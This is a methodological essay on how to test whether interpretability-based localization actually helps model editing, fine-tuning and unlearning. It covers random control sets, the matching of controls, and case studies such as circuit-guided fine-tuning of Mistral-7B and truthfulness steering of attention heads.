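Including the unedited model takes almost no extra work, and leaving it out can make a failure look like a success. Chen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on arithmetic while trying to preserve its performance on another task. The targeted arm clearly beat the full-parameter arm, but accuracy on arithmetic, which the training was meant to improve, never rose above its starting level. Comparing only the trained models would have shown a benefit, even though the best available choice for arithmetic was to leave the model unedited.

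The full-parameter arm shows whether restricting the edit is worthwhile at all, and it needs as much care as the targeted arm. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) traced much of fine-tuning's poor reputation among fact editors to how earlier researchers had run it. They found that even with a better procedure, training all the weights edited poorly and disrupted general abilities. A badly run full-parameter arm exaggerates the restriction effect, and therefore the targeted arm's total lead, but it can't distort the placement effect, which does not contain V(F).

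Comparing localization with matched random sets controls for the benefit of restricting the edit, and localization may then show no advantage. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) made two models forget facts about invented authors by training 10 percent of each model's value vectors, which are the rows of the second matrix in each MLP block. They gave higher scores to methods that preserved more of the model's other knowledge as it forgot more of the target. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, random sets averaged 0.529, while three localization methods scored 0.491, 0.522 and 0.525. In OLMo 2, random sets averaged 0.582 and the best localization method scored 0.542. The 0.004 gap in Llama between the random average and the best method is smaller than the variation between random draws, so it is a tie. Lee and colleagues also adapted two of the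 localization methods to rank value vectors, which may have weakened them because they were not designed for that.

A random arm's result in one setting is a poor guide to its result in another. Qian and colleagues compared random selection with nine other selection rules on a similar dataset of invented authors, and random selection beat seven of the nine under both of their unlearning objectives. They repeated the comparison on *LACUNA* (2026), a benchmark whose creators fixed in advance which weights would store the target information. Random selection came ninth out of ten there under one objective and last under the other. Each new experiment therefore needs its own random arm.

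A simple rule for choosing where to edit is a stronger baseline than a random set of locations, because it can avoid places where edits usually fail. Hase and colleagues tried several versions of the editing task, including one designed to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible. Even in that version, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results for each fact. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned 160 locations in a Llama model, five kinds of module in each of 32 layers, on 1,000 facts each. The model learned the new answers almost perfectly at nearly every location, but the locations differed in how well the edits carried over to rephrased questions and how much general ability survived. They used these results and similar ones in two other models to derive a rule of editing the second MLP matrix in a late layer.

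Such a rule is easy to follow but may have taken a lot of work to discover. If a researcher tries 160 locations and reports the best one as a simple rule, the comparison is with a search. The rule should come from earlier work or from other models, and the researcher should commit to it before seeing the results. A rule chosen this way may fit the new model badly, and beating it would then be weak evidence for localization. The late-layer rule worked well in Qwen2.5-7B, but layer 6 worked better. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the layers recommended in earlier work did not transfer reliably among the four models it studied.

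A simple rule can also select a type of component instead of a layer. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) compares training localized sets of components with training all MLP blocks, a random selection of MLP blocks, random components of every type, and the whole model. If localization mostly picks MLP blocks, training all of them tests whether choosing the type of component was enough, and training a random selection of them tests whether it mattered which ones were chosen.

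A simple rule may itself come from interpretability research, so a tie with it does not always mean that interpretability was useless. For instance, ROME edits a fixed layer in GPT-J that was chosen using causal tracing. If editing that layer works as well as searching for a new layer for each fact, the original tracing may still have been useful, though the later searches were unnecessary. Experimenters should therefore state whether they are testing one localization for the whole model or a separate one for each edit.

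The swapped-target arm tests whether localizing separately for each edit helps. The researcher localizes one set of model parts for a fact about the Space Needle and another for a fact about the Eiffel Tower, then edits each fact in the other's set. Both sets come from the same method, so they tend to be similar in size and in the kinds of parts they contain. If the correct assignment does no better than the swapped one, but both beat random sets, the method has found places that are good for editing in general, and one such set could serve for every fact. However, the two sets may overlap. *LACUNA* cites evidence that attribution methods pick out largely the same neurons for different memorized passages. When two sets share most of their members, swapping them changes little, so the two assignments will almost inevitably tie. The researcher should report the overlap and may need to pair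 facts whose sets differ.

Editing the lowest-ranked parts is a quick way to find out whether the ranking matters. If the top and bottom of the ranking give the same result, a pilot experiment can stop there. A large difference is harder to interpret, because the lowest-ranked parts may be far worse than ordinary ones. The ranking would then identify a few places to avoid but not help the researcher choose among the rest. The edit can also depend on the same data as the ranking. Wang and Veitch first used a standard edit that moves each head's activations along the direction separating true answers from false ones. They note that this direction may be mostly noise in a head with low probing accuracy. In that case, the edit would fail even if a better edit of the same head would succeed.

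Only a search can test whether the located part is the best place to edit, and a complete search is rarely possible. For example, there are about 6 × 10³⁴ ways to choose 16 heads from 1,024. Researchers therefore search a small family of sets. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* tries every set of four adjacent layers on 500 held-out facts and ranks the sets by how well edits succeed and generalize. It leaves damage to neighbouring facts out of the ranking because edits to the layers that did the least damage tended to be too weak. Qian and colleagues allow the target set to change during training, and they calculate that testing five candidates at each of five points would take 16 times as much compute as a single run.

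A search uses the results of edits to choose a set, which localization doesn't, so it is better to treat it as a ceiling than as a competitor. If S* is the best set found, then

share of the available benefit = (V(T) − V̄(R)) / (V(S*) − V̄(R))

Suppose random sets average 70 points and the targeted set scores 72. If the best set found, S*, scores 90, localization has captured a tenth of the available benefit. If S* scores only 73, localization has captured two-thirds of the benefit, but location hardly matters for this edit, and no localization method could have beaten random sets by much. The researcher should choose S* on some facts and score it on others, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high.

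Chen and colleagues found a ceiling of this kind without a search. They fine-tuned the whole model on arithmetic, located the circuit in the fine-tuned model, and then started again from the original model with that circuit as the target set. This circuit did substantially better than the one located before training, which had done no better than a random set of the same size. Location therefore mattered for this task, even though the usual way of choosing it had failed.

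### Matching the arms to the claim

Each of the five claims needs its own evidence, and for most of them one extra arm is decisive.

| Claim | Arm needed besides the targeted arm | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| The part carries the information | None; a probe or patching experiment | The information is readable there, or restoring it brings the answer back |
| Editing there works | Unedited model | V(T) is above zero |
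| It works better than editing elsewhere | Matched random, plus swapped-target if the claim concerns a particular fact | The placement effect is positive |
| It is the best place to edit | Best set found by search | The search finds nothing clearly better |
| The method chooses better than a cheap rule | Simple-rule | V(T) exceeds the rule's value by enough to repay the search |

The full-parameter arm is missing from this table because a lead over it supports none of the five claims. Such a lead can still matter a great deal to someone who wants a working edit, since a restricted edit may be much safer than ordinary training. But random sets can provide the same protection, as the BoolQ perplexities show. A paper that reports only targeted and full-parameter results measures the sum of the restriction and placement effects, and the placement effect could be zero or negative.

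A lead over random sets is better evidence because it shows that location matters, but it doesn't show that interpretability was needed to find the location. Suppose an edit scores 96 points at each of the first 27 layers of a model and zero at the last. A randomly chosen layer then scores 92.6 on average. A localization method that never picks the last layer beats this average by 3.4 points, but so does picking at random from the first 27 layers.

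Seth and colleagues pruned the same Llama model using several selection methods, permanently removing 30 percent of its structure each time. Pruning is not an edit in the usual sense, but it raises the same question of how to choose the parts. The model kept 51.9 percent of its original accuracy on BoolQ with random choices and 98.6 percent with IBCircuit, a circuit-discovery method. But it kept 102.7 percent with Taylor, a standard pruning score that uses gradients to estimate how much each part matters. With two other circuit-based methods, it kept only 57.1 and 50.2 percent. The figures come from one model, one task and one run, so the 4.1-point difference between IBCircuit and Taylor may not be reliable. IBCircuit's lead over random choices is much larger, but it doesn't show that circuit discovery has any advantage over Taylor, which takes less compute.

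The choice of rule mattered too. Removing the smallest weights, another common rule, kept only 50.1 percent, so IBCircuit would have looked clearly better in a comparison with that rule alone. The simple-rule arm should use the strongest simple rule known for the task. Researchers need to decide beforehand which rules count as simple, since Taylor uses gradients much as attribution patching does, and some people would call it a localization method.

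When computing time is short, the smallest defensible experiment has the unedited model, the targeted arm, several matched random sets and one simple rule for choosing where to edit, fixed in advance. Including both the random sets and the rule makes the results easier to interpret, much as the untreated group did in the CSAW shoulder trial. If the targeted arm ties with the rule and both beat the random sets, location matters but the rule is enough to choose it. If the targeted arm, the rule and the random sets all tie, either location doesn't matter for this edit or the experiment could not detect its effect.

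With 100 facts and five random sets for each, this design needs 700 edits, whereas a search over 160 locations would need 16,000. The full-parameter arm adds one run per fact and is necessary if a paper recommends localized editing over ordinary fine-tuning. If 700 edits are too many, the researcher can use fewer facts and accept a less precise answer. Dropping the simple rule instead would save only 100 edits and remove the only comparison that tests whether localization was worth the effort.

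## Matching the random target sets

Two target sets of the same size can still be very different. One might consist mostly of MLP weights in early layers and the other mostly of attention weights in late ones, and an edit might work better in the first for reasons unrelated to the fact or skill being edited. The experimenter therefore has to decide which properties of the located set every random set must share. Matching more properties rules out more rival explanations for a placement effect, but matching too many makes the random sets so similar to the located set that the comparison hardly tests localization.

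### What a random set may need to share

Size is the obvious property to match, but the number of components is a poor measure of it. In Mistral-7B, one MLP matrix has 112 times as many weights as the query matrix of one attention head. Chen and colleagues found that the model's circuit for induction contained 75 percent of its attention components but only 6 percent of its MLP components. A random set with the same number of components, drawn without regard to type, would contain about three-quarters of each type. It would therefore include about twelve times as many MLP matrices as the located set, and many more trainable weights. Drawing attention and MLP components separately, in the located set's proportions, removes this difference.

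Layers also differ in how strongly they affect the output. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, switches off small groups of attention heads and draws each random group from the same layers as the located group, with the same number of heads per layer and no heads in common. Excluding the located heads slightly changes the comparison, because the random groups then represent the rest of the model rather than the whole model. This kind of draw is impossible if the located set includes more than half of the heads in a layer.

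Some methods train every matrix but give some of them more room to change. They usually use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds to W. If W has m rows and n columns, the thin matrices have r(m + n) weights between them, where r is the adapter's rank. A random arm can keep the same list of ranks and shuffle them among matrices of the same type. Shuffling across types could change the number of trained weights, because in Mistral-7B an adapter of a given rank has over four times as many weights on an MLP matrix as on a head's query matrix.

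The norm of a matrix, a measure of the overall size of its entries, can matter too. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) reports that removing a prominent attention head in the model Gemma 4 31B did 2.8 times as much harm as removing heads with similar activations, but only 1.2 times as much as removing heads whose output matrices had a similar norm. In other cases norm explains very little. In *DV-Lens* (2026), altering selected columns of weight matrices gave the intended result in 30.82 percent of cases, compared with 3.13 percent for random columns of nearly the same norm.

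The size of the update is harder to match because it is known only after training. Two arms with the same learning rate and number of steps can end up at different distances from the original weights, and the arm that moved further might forget more for that reason alone. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, had this problem when editing activations. Directions scaled to the same length still produced edits of unequal size, which weakened the only result that had passed its control. Eftekharizadeh recommends matching whatever the inference depends on as closely as the construction allows, then measuring and reporting what remains unmatched. For fine-tuning, this would mean reporting how far the weights moved in each arm.

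### What matching takes away

Any property that the random sets share with the located set cannot count in favour of localization. Suppose an interpretability method correctly finds that a fact is best edited in layers 5 to 8. If every random set also comes from layers 5 to 8, the random edits benefit from that finding too, and the experiment tests only the choice of parts within those layers.

| Property shared by the random sets | Rival explanation it excludes | What localization can no longer take credit for |
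|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Training fewer weights did less damage | Finding how large the set should be |
| Ratio of attention to MLP parts | One type of block suits the edit better | Choosing the type of block |
| Number of parts in each layer | Some layers suit any edit | Choosing the layers |
| Adapter ranks | Some arms had more room to change | Deciding how unevenly to spread the ranks |
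| Weight norm | Parts with large weights affect everything | Finding parts that matter because their weights are large |
| Size of update | A bigger change does more | Getting the same result from a smaller change |

Researchers can measure these losses by using several random arms, each matched more closely than the last. Let V be the value of a target set, as defined earlier. Let R₁ be random sets that match the located set T only in size, R₂ sets that also match its mix of attention and MLP parts, and R₃ sets that match its layers as well. Then

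V(T) − V̄(R₁) = [V̄(R₂) − V̄(R₁)] + [V̄(R₃) − V̄(R₂)] + [V(T) − V̄(R₃)]

The three brackets give, in order, the benefit of choosing the right type of part, the right layers, and the right parts within those layers. If the four averages are 60 for R₁, 66 for R₂, 71 for R₃ and 72 for T, localization adds 12 points over random sets of the same size. But 11 of those points come from choosing the right type and layers, which a simple rule might also do. The split depends somewhat on the order in which the researcher adds the constraints, since the best layers for MLP blocks may not be the best for attention heads.

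Over-matching means forcing the random sets to share the property that makes localization work. In the extreme case, no random set is left to compare against. For example, if the located set is the whole MLP block of layer 6, no other set matches it in size, type and depth. Matching on norm can also over-match, though less obviously. If a head matters to a skill because training gave it a large output matrix, comparing it only with other large heads hides part of what localization found. Matching on update size has the same problem, since the main advantage of a good location may be that it needs only a small change.

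Close matching therefore makes a win more impressive but a tie harder to interpret. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) describes a defence that switches off selected attention heads in a vision-language model to protect it against images containing a misleading written word. On the easy and medium test sets, switching off random heads from the same layers worked as well, to within five of 3,166 questions. On the hard set, switching off the selected heads gave 28 more correct answers, a difference of less than one percentage point based on one random draw. The near-ties could mean that location was irrelevant, or that choosing the layers was enough. A second random set, drawn from any layer, would have helped to separate these explanations.

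By contrast, Zhang (2026) reports in *Seen but Unsaid* that restricted fine-tuning worked clearly better on located attention heads than on closely matched ones. Vision-language models often fail to match a point in one photograph to the corresponding point in another. Using simple drawn shapes, Zhang looked for attention heads that link corresponding regions of two images, and found 32 in one model and 16 in another. Training only the query and key weights of these heads, 0.02 percent of all parameters, raised accuracy on photographs by 25 to 28 percentage points. Training heads matched by layer, or heads from any layer that paid similar amounts of attention to the first image, raised accuracy less, so neither depth nor amount of attention alone explains the gain. LoRA adapters without this restriction reached higher accuracy still, though training the located heads gave much of the same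 improvement.

### Circuit-guided fine-tuning of Mistral-7B

The May 2026 study by Chen and colleagues matched its random sets on number and type but not on depth. They trained Mistral-7B on one of five target tasks: arithmetic, Boolean logic, choosing a pronoun of the right gender, judging the sentiment of a sentence, and resolving an ambiguous reference. At the same time they tried to preserve its performance on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The objective was

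loss on the target task + λ × loss on the task to preserve

with λ set to 1. Before training, they used circuit discovery to pick out 800 components, about a fifth of the total. A component was one weight matrix, such as the query matrix of a single head.

Chen and colleagues then compared full-parameter training with training only these 800 components, or only 800 random ones with the same ratio of attention to MLP parts. On arithmetic, both restricted methods clearly beat full training and did not differ substantially from each other. They also beat full training on the other four tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest that training fewer weights may simply have made optimization easier.

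The tie on arithmetic is stronger evidence against localization because the matching was loose. The random components could come from any layer, so a good choice of layers would have helped the targeted arm, yet that arm showed no clear advantage.

The unlearning scores given earlier for the same study combined two outcomes, which the next table reports separately. Forget efficacy is the share of target questions that the model gets wrong after training, and retained utility is its accuracy on OpenBookQA. The biology questions come from WMDP-Bio, a test of hazardous biological knowledge.

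| Task and outcome | Full-parameter | Matched random | Targeted | Restriction effect | Placement effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, forget efficacy | 0.685 | 0.716 | 0.736 | +0.031 | +0.020 |
| WMDP-Bio, retained utility | 0.467 | 0.441 | 0.457 | −0.026 | +0.016 |
| Induction, forget efficacy | 0.873 | 0.952 | 0.955 | +0.079 | +0.003 |
| Induction, retained utility | 0.324 | 0.359 | 0.367 | +0.035 | +0.008 |

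For biology, about two-fifths of the targeted arm's gain in forgetting came from placement. For induction, placement accounted for 0.003 of the 0.082 gain, or about 4 percent. In biology, restricting training to random components lowered retained utility by 0.026, and choosing the components by localization recovered only 0.016 of that. A user who cared mainly about general ability might therefore prefer full training, although that arm also forgot least.

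It is unclear how much such small differences mean. Chen and colleagues ran their fine-tuning experiments with five random seeds and describe the variation as small. But in separate runs that trained induction with no other task to preserve, accuracy varied widely between epochs (passes through the training data). The targeted arm led the random arm by 0.74 to 0.67 after nine epochs but trailed it by 0.89 to 0.92 after ten. A placement effect of 0.003 is far smaller than these swings.

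### Do the circuits move?

Chen and colleagues say the pattern arises because circuits move during training, so a circuit located beforehand can become out of date. They measure this movement with a metric they call circuit distance. For every connection between components, they compute how much cutting it changes the output, once before training and once after, then add up the absolute differences.

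When training could change every weight, connections involving attention changed more than those involving MLP blocks. Circuits for tasks that depend on attention, such as induction and reversing a list, also changed more than circuits for factual tasks. On this account, localization did better on biology than on induction because the biology circuit changed less. Further training changed the circuit even on questions that the model already answered perfectly.

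Training fewer components did not stop the circuits from changing. In biology unlearning, circuit distance for attention was 0.84 with full training, 1.05 in the targeted arm and 1.12 in the random arm. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the restriction froze components the model needed. The circuits changed less in the targeted arm than in the random arm, which fits their view that localization was a better guide for biology. For induction, the circuits changed by almost the same amount in both restricted arms.

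But the evidence for this explanation is indirect. The induction circuit may instead have been a poor guide because localization measured it less reliably, whether or not it later moved. Before any training, circuits located from two random fifths of the data had a rank correlation of 0.78 for biology and only 0.63 for induction, where 1 would mean perfect repeatability. The earlier finding that a circuit taken from the fully trained model works better as a target set fits both explanations, since training also tended to make the circuits more repeatable. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could locate the original circuit from much more data and check whether it still ties with random sets.

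If the 800 components omitted parts that training would need, a larger circuit should help. Chen and colleagues tried sizes from 500 to 4,000 on arithmetic and report that the located circuits came to outperform the random ones, with the best results at 3,000 to 3,500 components. The improvement was small, with arithmetic accuracy across all sizes ranging from 0.71 to 0.76 for located sets and from 0.72 to 0.75 for random ones. Accuracy on OpenBookQA stayed between 0.24 and 0.27 for both, about chance for four options.

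A set of 3,000 to 3,500 components covers nearly 80 percent of the model. A random set of that size would share nearly 80 percent of its members with the located set, so the two arms would train mostly the same weights. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that at this size the procedure is close to full fine-tuning and that claims for localization become tenuous.

### Localizing for the model after training

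If circuits do move, a method that predicts where they will end up should choose better target sets. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, built one. They first fine-tune the model very lightly, on 1 percent of the training data at 1 percent of the usual learning rate. This produces a small change in the weights, Δθ, which shows the direction in which training is heading. They then estimate the score that each part would have after full training:

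predicted score ≈ current score + ½ [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ

The current score comes from attribution patching. S is the rate at which that score changes as the weights change, and K is an estimate of how many times further than Δθ full training is likely to move the weights. The formula multiplies the average of the rates at the start and end of training by the distance between those two points. Because the right value of K is unknown, the method averages the results for ten values.

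They tested the method on Mistral-7B at two levels of detail. At the finer one, which they call the neuron level, training could change only the top-scoring 20 percent of individual weights. At the component level, every matrix had a LoRA adapter, and higher-scoring matrices got higher ranks, from 1 to 32 with an average of 8. For the random arm, they kept the same distribution of ranks but assigned the ranks to matrices at random. In the table, "static" means localization from the original model, "probing" means localization from the lightly tuned one, and "predictive" means the full formula. The figures are percentages of correct answers on the task being trained.

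| Task and level | Full-parameter | Random | Static | Probing | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, neuron level | 69.27 | 88.31 | 87.49 | 92.76 | 98.51 |
| Logic, component level | 99.73 | 99.64 | 99.75 | 99.96 | 100.00 |
| Language, neuron level | 94.03 | 95.03 | 95.52 | 96.10 | 96.31 |
| Language, component level | 96.33 | 96.86 | 96.33 | 96.21 | 97.55 |
| Arithmetic, neuron level | 15.66 | 43.77 | 55.83 | 87.16 | 98.79 |
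| Arithmetic, component level | 71.83 | 76.41 | 83.52 | 99.60 | 100.00 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that localization gives critical guidance and that anticipating the trained model works much better than relying on the current one. The table supports the second conclusion well. Predictive localization scored highest in all six rows, and at the neuron level it beat random selection by 10.2 points on logic and 55.0 on arithmetic. Gaps that large are probably not due to an unlucky random draw.

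Static localization, the kind most published methods use, has much more mixed support. It clearly beat random selection on arithmetic, by 12.1 points at the neuron level and 7.1 at the component level. In the other four rows the difference was less than one point, and random selection was ahead in two of them.

This is also hard to reconcile with the argument for the new method, which is that localization misleads most when a task is new to the model. Mistral-7B started with almost no ability at either Boolean logic or arithmetic, so static localization should have failed on both, but it helped most on arithmetic. In the May study, arithmetic was the task where located and random components tied. The two studies used different training objectives and units of selection, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but the effect of static localization on arithmetic evidently depends on such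 details.

Much of the predictive method's advantage came from the light fine-tuning alone. On arithmetic at the neuron level, switching from static to probing localization added 31.3 points, and the full formula added another 11.6. At the component level, probing already reached 99.60 percent. The formula was more useful on harder arithmetic, with longer numbers and more steps, where probing deteriorated sharply.

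Chen and colleagues also report that the extrapolated part of the score was at least ten times as large as the current score, even for the top-ranked components. The method's success is therefore weak evidence that a circuit found in the original model shows where to train. Most of the useful information seems to come from how training begins to change the model. A much simpler rule, such as training the weights that move furthest during the light fine-tuning, might give some of the same benefit. Adding it as a simple-rule arm would take very little extra work.

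Three features of the table call for caution:

- The full-parameter column differs between the two levels, with 15.66 percent on arithmetic at one and 71.83 at the other, so the two figures can't describe the same training procedure. The arithmetic questions had seven options, and 15.66 percent is barely better than guessing. Elsewhere in the paper, Chen and colleagues use the fully fine-tuned model as a stand-in for the ideal one because it performs its task well. The full-parameter arm at the neuron level was probably badly trained, and if so the restriction effect of 28.1 points on arithmetic is too large.
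- The language scores for the predictive method are exactly ten points higher than in the main results, where they are 86.31 and 87.55. This suggests an error or a different selection of tests.
- There are no error bars, and no indication of how many random sets each figure represents.

The random arm could also have been matched more closely. Its rank distribution came from the predictive method, so it may not closely match the static method's distribution. Ranks could go to any layer, so the placement effects include any benefit from choosing good layers. A random arm also matched on layer would show how much of the 55-point lead depends on the choice of individual weights.

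### Why one random draw is too few

The matched random arm is meant to estimate the average result over all sets that meet the matching criteria. If results vary between sets with a standard deviation of σ, a single draw typically misses that average by about σ, and the average of k draws misses it by about σ/√k. If σ is 10 points, one draw is typically off by about 10 points and the average of twenty draws by about 2. A single draw also doesn't show how large σ is, so the reader cannot tell whether the comparison is reliable or due to luck.

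Random draws can differ a great deal. Wang and Veitch drew 24 single heads at random, and only five worked as well as tuning every head, so the result of an experiment with one draw would have depended on which head was drawn. Xu recommends at least five draws when a random group has a large or surprising effect, and considers one enough when the effect is small and one-sided. But such a draw can also be unrepresentative.

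In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) used 40 random controls for each group of attention heads they tested. Mechanist is a system of AI agents that designs and runs interpretability experiments. In one study, it looked for heads that handle beliefs. If a model is told that James believes the World Cup final is in Los Angeles, it should answer "Los Angeles" when asked what James thinks and "New Jersey" when asked where the final really is. The system ranked the heads of the one-billion-parameter model Pythia-1B by how sensitive the answers were to each head's weights, then switched off the top candidates.

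Twenty of the controls switched off the same number of randomly chosen heads. The other twenty switched off the same number of individual weights, scattered at random. The random heads show whether losing any head would do similar harm, and the scattered weights show whether losing that many weights anywhere would. Wang and colleagues accepted a group of heads as located only if it met all of these conditions:

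1. Switching the group off lowered accuracy on the target task by at least 0.30.
2. The drop exceeded the average for random heads by at least two standard deviations.
3. Accuracy on the other belief task and on plain factual questions fell by no more than 0.10.
4. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by no more than 5 percent.

The second condition requires repeated draws, because one draw has no standard deviation. In Pythia-1B, switching off a single head in layer 4 lowered accuracy on questions about what James thinks from 0.86 to 0.34, while perplexity rose only from 7.96 to 8.05. Switching off three other heads lowered accuracy on questions about reality from 0.78 to 0.21. Switching off randomly chosen heads changed little. These controls matched the number of heads but not the layers, so localization's advantage over them includes the benefit of finding the right layer as well as the right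 head. For the single head, random sampling was hardly necessary, since the model has only 128 heads and a researcher could switch off each in turn.

Wang and colleagues used weaker controls when they tried to improve the behaviour than when they explained it. Amplifying the belief heads that suited each question raised Pythia-1B's accuracy by 8.8 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for a hint in the prompt, but they did not report amplifying random heads. The belief heads' importance to the behaviour makes them good candidates, but it doesn't show that amplifying them works better than amplifying other heads. In a separate experiment on a model that generates DNA sequences, they compared the chosen internal feature with only one random feature.

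More draws also make it easier to see whether a result depends on the matching criteria. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) uses 20 random sets matched by layer and 20 matched by both layer and attention. One located set beat all 20 sets matched by both, but not all 20 matched by layer alone. Matching on attention evidently did not make that comparison harder, perhaps because it excluded some influential heads, or perhaps by chance. Two of the comparisons used 250 layer-matched draws, which also allow much smaller p-values than 20 draws can.

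Testing that many random sets is practical when each test only switches heads off, but fine-tuning a model 250 times takes far more compute. If an experiment covers many facts, the researcher can draw a new random set for each one, so 100 facts provide 100 draws with only one edit per fact. This estimates the average placement effect well, but not the effect for any particular fact. An experiment with only three tasks, like the comparison of static and predictive localization, would get too few draws this way and needs several random sets for each task.

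## Giving every arm an equally good edit

Editing the located parts can work better than editing even closely matched random sets simply because the edit suits the located parts better. Researchers often develop an editing method on the parts that localization picked out, so its settings fit those parts. Some methods use the same data to choose the parts and to determine how to change them. The placement effect then combines the benefit of the location with the benefit of a better-fitting edit.

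### Steering attention heads towards true answers

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to make language models more truthful by adding a vector to the outputs of selected attention heads. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with several true and false answers. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on each question followed by a true or a false answer, and record every head's output at the last token.
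2. Train a probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones, and keep the heads whose probes are most accurate on held-out answers.
3. For each of these heads, subtract the average output for false answers from the average for true ones. The result gives a direction, θ.
4. While the model writes, add α·σ·θ to the head's output at every token. Here σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ, and α is a strength that the researcher chooses.

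The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by always declining to comment. The method raised Alpaca-7B's score from 32.5 to 65.1 percent.

Wang and Veitch repeated the procedure on Alpaca-7B with 16 of its 1,024 heads. They drew 16 random sets of 16 heads for comparison, computed directions for them in the same way, and tried a range of strengths. Steering the located heads gave much higher scores (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), while steering the random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. The p-value is less exact than it looks, because ranking one located set against 16 random ones can't give a value below 1/17. The calculation must rest on further assumptions or count several scores from each set. Still, the difference was large and consistent.

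Wang and Veitch suspected that the recipe itself had favoured the located heads, because steps 2 and 3 use the same activations. To see how strong this bias could be, suppose a head's output has 128 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and the researcher averages over 2,000 true and 2,000 false answers. Sampling error then adds a random vector of length about 0.36 to the difference between the averages. If the actual difference has length 2, a good probe is about 84 percent accurate, and the estimated direction has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the right one (1 would be a perfect match). If the actual difference is only 0.1, the probe is about 52 percent accurate and the similarity is 0.27. Choosing heads by probe accuracy therefore also selects heads whose directions step 3 estimates accurately, and adjusting the strength of an edit cannot correct an inaccurate direction.

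### The same heads with an optimized edit

To remove this advantage, Wang and Veitch trained a separate edit for each set of heads. They paired true and false answers to the same question and used IPO, an objective for training on such preferences. If p is the edited model's probability for an answer and p₀ the unedited model's, training minimizes the sum over all pairs of

[log(p(true)/p₀(true)) − log(p(false)/p₀(false)) − 1/(2τ)]²

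The first two terms measure how far the edit has shifted the model towards the true answer and away from the false one. The last term sets a target for that shift, so shifting the model further doesn't lower the loss. The experiments used values of τ from 0.1 to 0.5, which gave targets from 5 down to 1.

The edit was a rank-1 LoRA adapter on the matrix through which each attention block writes to the residual stream. It changes the block's contribution by

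⟨a, o⟩ · (sum over heads h of W_h b_h)

where o holds the outputs of all the heads in the layer and W_h is the part of the matrix that belongs to head h. The vector b_h has the same role as the steering direction in the original method. The number ⟨a, o⟩, the inner product of a and o, sets the strength separately at each token. To confine the edit to a chosen set, Wang and Veitch kept b_h at zero for every other head.

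Wang and Veitch first trained the adapters with all heads included, which gave far better results than the original steering. Under this training, random sets of heads often matched the located heads. The same random sets had failed under the original steering, so their earlier failure came from the edit. Wang and Veitch compare these results to fine-tuning the entire model, but the all-heads version trained only rank-1 changes to attention output matrices. It is therefore a good reference for edits of this kind, but not a full-parameter arm.

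With the original method, restricting the edit to selected heads had also seemed to help. Li and colleagues found that steering every head in LLaMA-7B scored 35.4 percent, compared with 42.3 percent for selected heads, even after they tuned the strength for each. With optimized edits, the unrestricted version no longer did worse.

Five of the 24 single heads that Wang and Veitch tried also matched the unrestricted edit, so the extra freedom that sixteen heads give an optimizer may not fully explain their success. That result is compatible with a true rate of about 7 to 42 percent, which would mean at least 70 such heads in the model.

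These single-head edits restrict only b, which determines what the edit writes, while a can read from all 32 heads in the layer. An edit that writes through a random head could therefore use information about truthfulness from another head in the same layer that scored well on probing. Restricting a as well would make the test stricter. Sets of heads spread over more layers also get more trainable parameters, because each layer has its own a.

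The located heads had a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, but it was smaller than under the original steering. That test compares the probabilities a model gives to fixed answers, which are much like those used to train the probes. A model may give a true answer a higher probability than a false one yet write something else. Wang and Veitch suggest that the located heads might be special for what the model "knows" but not for what it writes, and they caution that the evidence for even this is not rigorous.

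### The optimizer-strength objection

A strong optimizer may be able to install new behaviour almost anywhere and leave the original mechanism untouched, so equal success at random heads does not show that truthfulness was spread across those heads before the edit. Yang and colleagues made near-perfect edits at almost all of 160 locations, a result that fits this explanation and the idea that each fact was stored in all of them equally well.

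Experiments on behaviours with a known origin support the objection. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) describes fine-tuning models that had a steering edit built into their weights. The steered behaviour could fade substantially, yet across 20 runs the training reversed at most 0.79 percent of the edit. The amount reversed did not correlate significantly with how far the old behaviour returned. Training had altered the behaviour through other changes to the weights, so the location of those changes was a poor guide to where the behaviour came from.

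An optimized intervention can even create a connection that the model does not normally use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained an intervention on Pythia-1B that made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, as in "the man is" but "the woman are". No competent English model follows such a rule. The intervention connected a direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects to an unrelated direction that pushes the verb towards singular or plural. The adapters in the truthfulness experiment have a similar form, since a reads one direction and b writes another.

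Sutter and colleagues then trained an intervention on Llama-3.1-8B that appeared to control carrying in two-digit addition. Removing the two dimensions the intervention used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, and removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1. The intervention could control the answer through dimensions the model barely needed. However, models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so a small drop is strong but not conclusive evidence that the part was unused.

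With enough flexibility, such methods can't distinguish one algorithm from another. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. In its experiments, the matches were almost perfect even for networks with random weights. An editing experiment with an unlimited optimizer could fail in the same way, with every target set reaching the maximum score.

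This objection is a reason to accept Wang and Veitch's main conclusion that a successful edit is weak evidence for localization. But it also means their edits are not enough to support their remark that truthfulness "does not appear to be localizable." Finding out which heads the unedited model relies on requires a different experiment, such as one that removes heads.

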